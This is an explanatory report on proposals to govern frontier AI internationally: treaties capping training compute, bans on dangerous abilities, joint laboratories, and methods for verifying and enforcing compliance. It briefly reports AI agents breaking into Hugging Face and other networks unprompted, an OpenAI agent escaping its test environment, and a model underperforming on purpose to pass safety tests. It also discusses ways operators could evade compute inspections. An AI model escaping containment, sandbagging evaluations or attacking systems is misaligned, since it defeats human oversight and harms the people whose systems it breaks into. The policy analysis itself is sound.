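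Altman returned to the idea in June 2026, when he and Pachocki called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, partly so that the world could slow frontier development "when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They did not mention inspections or audits. In the same post, they said they expected AI systems to be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They thought this was necessary for making AI safe, but automated research is also the technology most likely to speed up AI development.

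In the week of 13 October, Sam Altman described three possible endings of the AI race to his staff. The Information first reported his remarks, and Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) retells its story. In one ending, an agency like the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power. In another, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge. In the third, one company would build a self-improving AI, grow far richer than its rivals and cut off their chip supply.

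Altman reportedly favoured the agency and called the last ending "terrible". He named it the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky. The name is odd because Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

Altman's preference was not yet company policy, since OpenAI planned to take up to a year to decide which path to promote. He also complained that there were few proposals for a speed limit on AI and that almost none were workable, according to Inc. Russia, which also retold the story. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he added that OpenAI could not risk falling behind its rivals. He was describing a prisoner's dilemma from one player's point of view. But OpenAI could do more to get out of it, because neither of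 its posts proposes a threshold, a voting rule or a way to bring in China.

### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in favour of an AI body like the IAEA in 2023. His High-level Advisory Body decided against recommending one in its September 2024 report, but its members wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

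That condition explains much of their caution, since they evidently thought the risks had not yet met it. They found that most countries had no voice, that existing efforts were poorly coordinated, and that governments did not turn principles into practice. A scientific panel, a dialogue and a small office in the Secretariat were reasonable answers to these problems. Governments then refused to create even the office, so they were far from accepting an inspectorate.

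The case for an agency is now stronger by the advisers' own condition. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Australian government networks and RubyGems, a library of shared software, without being instructed to. A few companies still build nearly all of the most capable systems. The politics have not improved, however, since President Trump rejects any international scheme to govern AI.

### A treaty against large training runs

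Scientists and campaigners who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone want nobody to build it, a simpler demand than inspections and audits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote the most detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

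Their draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits the training that might lead to it:

- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only approved methods.
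- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Developers may not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

These limits are very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Trager and colleagues used 10²⁴ as an example of where licensing might start, but MIRI's researchers would ban training above that level. People could keep using the models that already exist, including much larger ones. Developers would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips can do 10²² operations in about a week. An American or Chinese university that trained a model on them for two weeks would therefore need the signature of an inspector from the other country.

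The head of a new technical body could license exceptions, even above 10²⁴ operations, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. An executive council would supervise this body. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto an exception. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members and votes by majority. They chose this design because no agreement would work without both countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

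The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and have strong controls against misuse. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the parties would review the agreement every three years, and a state could leave with 12 months' notice. Both powers would therefore have to agree to relax the limits, but either could cause the agreement to collapse by leaving.

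The best argument for stopping early is that nobody knows how much more training would be too much. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog. Waiting also makes a ban harder to enforce. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who could run it. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* adds that better algorithms and smaller chips may make monitoring impossible within a few years.

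*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a good objection to Yudkowsky's book, which also calls for a treaty. Showing that superintelligence would be catastrophic does not show that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now, and the book defends those two claims much less fully than the first. Scher and colleagues partly fill this gap by arguing against waiting, but they are less convincing on whether a treaty would hold.

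### Banning dangerous abilities

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has worked on several versions of a ban. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide limit on training compute, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*.

This plan would prohibit superintelligence and some abilities that might lead to it, such as improving other AI systems at machine speed or breaking out of a controlled environment. Limits on computing power would support these prohibitions, and regulators could tighten the limits as algorithms improved. National regulators would license advanced work below the limits, and a joint international laboratory could do research forbidden to everyone else. The ban would last at least 20 years while scientists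 learned to measure intelligence and to design AI that people can control, and the results would determine what came next.

A ban on abilities is closer to what people fear than a ban on operations. The OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment in 2026 would clearly have broken such a ban, but inspectors would have learned of the breach only after the escape. Scher and colleagues also prefer to limit abilities, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The two kinds of limit work best together, with the limit on operations applied before training and the limit on abilities applied after it.

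Miotti has become more insistent since the summer's incidents. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

### One laboratory for the most dangerous research

CERN lets states share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" range from a shared research centre to an institution with a monopoly on frontier AI development.

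Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project is mild enough that no government would feel threatened by it. But companies would go on competing, so it would not slow anyone down.

At the other extreme, Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in October 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at all mental tasks. The consortium's members would agree by treaty to ban development of the most advanced systems everywhere except within the consortium.

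Altman's "Demis plan" lies somewhere in between. The leading laboratories would merge, or work under one organisation that supplied models to the participating countries. Hassabis once talked of a CERN for AI, but the standards body he proposed in July 2026 would keep the companies separate. Infobae calls the companies' planned Standards Authority a reduced version of the merger, but this is misleading because its members would still compete.

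The main attraction of a joint laboratory is that it would end the race among its members. In the two-country example, each side races because it fears falling behind, and partners who own the same system would not have that fear. Guards and inspectors would have a few sites to watch instead of dozens. Unlike a plain ban, the laboratory could also offer members a share in the most advanced AI in return for giving up their own projects.

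CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. An international AI laboratory that published everything would show outsiders how to build the systems it was meant to control, so it would need the secrecy of a weapons programme. Yet American and Chinese scientists would have to work side by side on the most valuable technology either country has, and either government could learn what it needed, leave and carry on alone.

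*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes giving an international organisation and every participating state the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work anywhere, so that a country that left the agreement to race would expect the others to stop it. But any member could also halt the shared project for selfish reasons, so it may not run for long.

Some people who fear superintelligence would rather slow its development than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Under this plan, several companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Whether this is wiser than a ban depends largely on whether people can safely use AI to solve the hardest problems in AI safety. Sceptics in *New report*, a LessWrong forum discussion of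 MIRI's draft, think that an AI able to do this work would already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, a joint laboratory or a slowdown would still make the mistake of building dangerous AI, though with more care. Scher and colleagues could accept a globally monitored project, but only after alignment research has made much more progress.

### Where to draw the line

All these proposals need a threshold, but nobody knows at what level AI systems become dangerous. If governments set the threshold too high, the agency fails to stop dangerous systems, and if they set it too low, the agency forbids a great deal of harmless work.

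As with licensing thresholds, better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. A developer could then reach the banned level of ability in about a week, without telling anyone, on 16 chips that cost around $500,000 in 2025. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the "transformer" design behind today's language models was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

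MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as training. The draft would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, while the council considered the change. This addresses the problem, but it is the most worrying part of the plan. An idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a ban on publishing or even pursuing certain mathematics would seriously restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues admit they dislike restricting research too.

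### What a ban would cost

Altman and his co-authors argued in 2023 for building superintelligence because they expected it to increase prosperity enormously, and because they thought that stopping it might take "something like a global surveillance regime", which could still fail. A long ban would delay the dangers, but also new medicines and other discoveries. MIRI's exceptions for specialised systems would preserve some of these benefits, but probably not those that depend on a very capable general system.

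Supporters of a ban reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. The strength of the case for a ban depends heavily on the size of the risk. As a rough calculation, suppose a 20-year ban removed a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people, preventing 800 million expected deaths. To match that, the banned AI would have to save 40 million lives a year, or about two thirds of all the deaths in the world. If the risk were 1%, it would have to save 4 million a year, which much better medicine might achieve. Including future generations would strengthen the case for a ban, and including benefits other than saved lives would weaken it. The calculation also assumes that the ban works.

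The 10% figure is disputed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. But even a 3% risk would be a strong reason for much more caution than companies show today.

### Power in a few hands

An agency that knew where every large chip cluster was, and could stop the work on it, would have great power over the world economy. MIRI's draft would give most of that power to two governments. They would appoint the technical head, approve the budget and set the limits, and other countries would get a vote only if the two admitted them to the council. A joint laboratory would concentrate power further, because whoever controlled it might control the world's most capable technology.

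Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with one to ten people. Altman's third ending describes much the same danger. However, this reply works only if the superintelligence obeys its makers, and MIRI's main argument for a ban is that it probably would not. The two arguments are compatible, since a government may fear both outcomes without knowing which is more likely. But someone who expects alignment to be easy and worries mostly about tyranny has little reason to prefer an agency run by the US and Chinese governments to competition among several companies.

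Better design would reduce the danger. An AI agency could give advanced states reserved seats without vetoes, as the IAEA's Board does, publish its decisions, and let courts review them. But these protections would make the agency less attractive to the two governments whose membership matters most.

### The years a treaty takes

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. If an AI treaty took as long, and the computing power needed to train a system with a given ability kept falling by a factor of three a year, that requirement would be almost 20,000 times lower by the time the treaty was signed.

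Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. This history is good evidence that such agreements are possible. It is less useful for judging when governments would agree, because they had seen what nuclear and chemical weapons do before they agreed to control them. Scher and colleagues, who rely heavily on the same history, concede that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective.

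Others would not wait for a treaty. In *Statement*, written on behalf of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to license AI systems before development and release, halt work on AI that improves itself, and keep companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of its market. A large market like the European Union could do a lot of this alone, but it could not stop an American company from training a model in the United States for American customers.

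The nuclear agency was created fairly quickly. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its Statute took effect about three and a half years later, in July 1957. About as much time has passed since OpenAI's first post, and governments have shown no public sign of beginning to negotiate an AI equivalent.

MIRI's researchers suggest that governments work toward adopting their draft in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The September agreement between the two countries on AI incidents resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has offered to discuss a limit on training.

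## Could inspectors tell whether states and companies comply?

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre today if the host government let them in, but they could not yet reliably tell what the chips had been computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation now but probably could after five years of serious effort. Many proposals for inspecting AI borrow from nuclear safeguards, but those took decades to develop, and they cover physical material, which cannot be copied as an AI model can.

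### How nuclear inspectors look for missing material

A state under full safeguards declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and provides the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material enters, moves and leaves. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count items such as fuel rods, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the state's figures and the operator's records. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements.

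Inspectors cannot trace every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and a bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

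The agency also has to decide how quickly it must notice a loss. An older edition of the glossary, on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, gives goals of one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, so a monthly check might come too late to prevent it, and safeguards work mainly by deterring states that expect to be caught.

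Accounts can also be accurate but incomplete. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA began looking harder for undeclared material and sites, and since 1997 it has asked states to accept a protocol that gives it more information and access. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

The nuclear record is a weaker guide to inspecting great powers, because the IAEA's 2024 conclusions on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

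### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member that suspects another of violating the treaty request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that state's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accused state can still protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random.

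An AI agreement would need a similar right but could not use the same timetable. That timetable gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Chemical traces can survive that long, but an operator can delete a model in minutes. Inspectors would therefore need records that the operator had already handed over and could no longer change.

No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because an open accusation is a serious diplomatic step and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement would have to rely mostly on routine checks, which accuse nobody.

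### What would inspectors count?

AI's closest equivalents to plutonium are advanced chips, the large data centres that house them, and the electricity they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why governments focus on computing power instead of data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training sites, sellers can deny chips to a buyer, and anyone with access can count operations. Advanced chips also came from fewer than two dozen factories as of 2023.

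Electricity use is the least precise of the three. A training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, and satellites can detect the heat, so a large site is hard to hide completely. But a climate simulation can look much the same from outside. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would produce a false alarm.

The comparison between chips and plutonium is weakest when it comes to how they are used. The same 10,000 chips can train a dangerous model, help to design a drug or answer customers' questions, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides this task into four questions. Inspectors need to know whether the declared work happened as the operator claims, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres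 did anything else, and whether anyone has hidden data centres or enough scattered chips to do the same job. A cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering, so even excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if a state can easily build secret ones.

The main methods differ a good deal in what they reveal and how close they are to use.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
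|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Chips that vanish or turn up in the wrong country | Who owns chips, and roughly where | Near-term; no international registry exists |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing, extra or undeclared chips | The site's layout, equipment and size | Technically possible now; needs governments' consent |
| Reports of training runs | Declared breaches, and false reports if someone can check them | Size and timing; a full check also needs the model and data | Reporting exists; independent checks are still research |
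| Hardware that attests to its use | Which program ran, and for how long | Very little if secure, potentially everything if not | Some parts on sale, some in pilots, complete systems only designed |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden sites, false records and anything else staff know | Whatever the person reveals | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |

### Following the chips

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record every sale and move until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

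Inspectors could also use a chip's response time to help verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method locates the secret key that signs the reply, so it fails if someone can extract the key from the chip.

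The US Congress is considering whether to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a Chip Security Act with this requirement in 2026, and senators added a companion version to the annual defence bill. Such a law would help Washington find smuggled chips, but it could not support an agreement with Beijing because it would give Beijing no information about chips in America.

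### Checking what the chips did

Laws that use compute thresholds depend on companies' own reported figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to confirm these figures.

An inspector can check a developer's report of a training run by repeating part of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. The inspector then picks one interval, reruns it from the saved copy at its start, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a training record that an inspector could verify with substantially less work than repeating the whole run, though the work would still grow with the run's length.

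Inspectors cannot reasonably require an exact match, because two honest runs on different equipment can differ slightly through rounding. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check that accepts such differences up to a limit set by experiment. This is sensible, but any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Mathematical proofs of the whole computation would be stricter, but they still take too much computing power for routine use on large models.

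Repeating a run also requires the developer's most valuable secrets, the model and its data. Harack and colleagues would deal with this by separating the evidence from the secrets:

1. Equipment in the data centre computes a "hash" of the data, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The inspectors keep the hash but cannot work out the data from it.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes to check.
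3. The operator sends the matching data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. If anyone has changed the data, the hash no longer matches.
4. Software that both sides have approved checks the data against the rules, and the inspectors learn only the result.

Nobody has built such a neutral data centre, and two rival governments would have to trust it with some of their companies' most valuable information. The fingerprinting is further along. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator could monitor the line to the inspectors to check that it carried only hashes. They had not built the device, but thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

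Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of every one. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of including at least one false record, however many records there were in total. But the sample covers only traffic that passed through the device. It would miss someone carrying a disk out of the building, and would catch a secret computation only when the results left.

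### Chips that report on themselves

Some of the checking could happen inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a statement about the software it is running, using a key built in at the factory. Ansari notes that the chip's protected mode did not yet work across many chips at once, as frontier training requires. Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would support this.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that records what the chip does and can sign claims about it. Forcing the enclosure open would erase the signing key. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), even breakable enclosures would be adequate for verification if nobody could tamper with many of them unnoticed. The seals used by nuclear inspectors work on the same principle.

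Ansari cites estimates that new features inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Trust is an even harder problem than this delay, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. American and Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to worry about what else a monitoring circuit from the other country might do.

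Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to cables and servers. These can use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine, and focused teams might build them within months. Two groups have begun this work. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computation, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures and successes. A rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, but attacking a small system is the right way to find out which methods are worth scaling up.

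### People who talk

Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as the closest to ready of their methods, since they need no new technology. An employee might know about a hidden site or a second set of records that no sensor would detect. To limit the damage to legitimate secrets, they suggest narrow, non-public channels for staff to report a breach to inspectors without making other information public.

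Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to those responsible. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but a law like this wouldn't help someone whose own government is committing the breach. That person needs a safe way to contact foreign inspectors and probably somewhere to live afterwards. Automation may also make whistleblowing less effective, because a project run mostly by AI agents needs fewer people who could report a breach.

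### A threshold that weakens every year

A limit of 10²⁶ operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can build more capable AI with the same amount of computation, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2030 as they were in 1980.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The central figure is close to the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use in their draft treaty, while a factor of six is a fast case, slightly above the range. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, and the computing power needed for dangerous abilities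 may fall at a different rate.

The table shows how many operations a developer would need for an ability that takes 10²⁶ today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

For inspectors, the number of chips matters more than the number of operations. If 16 H100 chips can do 10²² operations in a week, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 12,400 chips for 90 days. If the operations needed for the same result fall by a factor of three each year, about 150 chips would be enough after four years. If they fall by a factor of six each year, about 10 would be enough. Inspectors can find a building with 12,400 chips, but 10 chips fit in an ordinary office. Faster chips would reduce these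 numbers further.

Small gaps in the accounts would also start to matter. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, and its operator can prove what they were doing 95% of the time. The unexplained 5% comes to 720,000 chip-hours a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 27 million chip-hours, so hiding one in the gap would take more than three years today. If the chip-hours needed for an equivalent run fell threefold each year, hiding one would take about two weeks after four years, and inspectors who are adequate today would be nearly useless with the same equipment.

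A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as training runs grow. Ansari estimates that frontier training runs double in size every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would be 256 times bigger after four years, and many ordinary models would exceed a limit that once covered only the frontier. Governments can revise the threshold, as the EU's AI Act allows, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

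Training compute doesn't capture other ways to make a system more capable, such as training an existing model further, teaching a new model from a larger one's answers, or giving a finished model more computing power when people use it. A compute threshold is therefore best for catching the first system with a dangerous new ability, which will usually come from a very large run. If inspectors can reliably detect runs down to 10²⁵ operations, they can detect runs that produce an ability first requiring 10²⁶ until the compute it needs falls tenfold. That would take about 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. Governments would have that long to prepare for wider access.

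### Does copying defeat inspection?

The newsletter Regroup Playbook, which prefers civil aviation as a model for AI, argues that people can easily copy, modify and share software across borders, "making nuclear-style verification nearly impossible". Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a general ban was technically close to impossible, because the most advanced work may be secret, the technology spreads quickly and has many users, and people can build it into many other systems.

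Once someone has put a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on the internet, inspectors cannot get them back. But making a more capable model is much harder than copying an existing one, and still takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house the chips. Nuclear inspectors cannot withdraw published physics either, but they can monitor nuclear material and plants. AI inspectors could do much the same with chips and data centres.

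This reply may not hold for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that distributed training would work well and that algorithms would improve fast, and they still expected verification to be possible. But under those conditions inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, so there would be many more sites to inspect and more companies with a reason to object.

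Calling verification "nearly impossible" is therefore too strong for frontier training in the next few years, but about right for models that anyone can already download. The nuclear analogy will get worse as training requires fewer chips, and Ansari warns that the best monitoring hardware may not arrive until about the time chip factories stop being so concentrated.

### Training, use and behaviour

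Even perfect checks on training would leave two other matters open: where people run the finished model, and how it behaves.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so every copy of a trained model is a concern. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside closely guarded data centres and monitoring how people use the model there. They also describe a way to let a data centre serve customers without letting it train large models. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text, but not the much larger flow of data between groups that a big training run requires. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables, without seeing any code. The method is one of the more practical ideas in the field because it would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

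Rules on AI in weapons are much harder to verify because a weapon such as a drone moves, operates in secret and may be in use in a war. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of these rules even after five years of work.

Secure hardware could prove that the model a national institute tested is the same one customers are using, which would prevent a company from submitting a safer version for the test. But it would not make the test a better measure of the model's behaviour. If a model underperforms on purpose and the testers do not notice, the inspectors will certify a wrong result even if they do their own job properly.

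Checking compliance with a limit on training would reveal little about how AI systems behave. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done so even if every training run behind them had complied with a compute threshold. A gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed might have kept fingerprints of the agents' outgoing traffic, which would have helped investigators afterwards, but it would not have detected an attack.

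### If governments signed an agreement tomorrow

With today's tools, inspectors can verify that chips are switched off much more easily than they can verify what running chips are doing. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore require operators to power down any chips about which inspectors could not get enough assurance, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, likewise expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to reopen.

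David Krueger, an AI researcher, would intervene earlier in the supply chain by halting chip production. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this would be more robust than a complicated system of technical checks, according to openparliament.ca. He is probably right, since there would be no new chips to monitor. But a halt would also cut off the supply of chips for harmless uses, and it would do nothing about the chips that already exist.

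AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is partly right to dispute the common view that technology is the obstacle to a slowdown. Political consent could make up for a lot of missing technology, because inspectors who can enter any data centre need fewer sophisticated devices. But consent also depends on technology, since governments are unlikely to open their most valuable sites until someone can show that inspectors will not take secrets from them.

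Governments could start testing whether inspectors can detect violations before they agree on any limits. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their methods, and two years later a treaty limiting nuclear tests came into force. A similar trial for AI could begin in a single data centre with nothing secret in it, where each side would try to cheat while the other tried to catch it.

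## Who could enforce international rules on AI if a major power refused?

No existing institution could force the United States or China to obey an international rule on AI that it had rejected. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The UN Security Council can bind every state, but it cannot act against its five permanent members, which include both countries. Other governments can still put pressure on a country that refuses by closing their markets, withholding chips, fining companies or publishing what they find. These measures work fairly well on companies and small states, but much less well on the US and Chinese governments, which matter most.

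### What the Security Council can and cannot do

Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions (Article 25). If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order every member to impose sanctions (Article 41), and it can authorise the use of force (Article 42). A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and it fails if the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain votes against it.

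The Council has occasionally used this power to make law for every state. In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states, including those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to pass laws against terrorists acquiring such weapons. A similar resolution could require every government to stop AI companies from helping terrorists make pathogens. States would not have to ratify it, and all five permanent members have good reasons to want it. This may be the most useful thing the Council could do about AI, though it would not limit what those five governments build themselves.

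The nuclear system depends on the UN Security Council for punishment. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council then decides whether to act.

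The UN Security Council did very little about North Korea for more than three years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board reported the country to the Council in February 2003, a month after North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China opposed sanctions, and the Council did not impose broad ones until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The Council later added a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. In March 2024, the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons when Russia vetoed its renewal, which 13 of the Council's 15 members had supported. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team, which can publish evidence but has no UN mandate.

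A permanent member can also use its veto to protect itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Even the abstention rule has not always prevented such a veto. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. If an AI inspectorate caught an American or Chinese company breaking a limit, it would report to a Council where the company's own government could block any response.

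Governments could try to write a treaty that avoids the Council. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a country that wins a trade dispute raise tariffs against the loser, and the loser cannot veto this alone. But the United States has blocked the system by refusing to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing country can now stall a case by appealing. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would also need judges, inspectors and a budget, and a major power could refuse to approve any of these.

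### The briefing of 23 September 2026

The Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023 and discussed them again in 2024. France called the September 2026 meeting, which its foreign minister chaired. Beforehand, a European diplomat told Reuters that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*). That question matters legally because the Council has to find a threat to peace before it can order sanctions. An AI agent's attack on a nuclear power's command system could plausibly qualify, but a company's failure to run a safety test probably would not.

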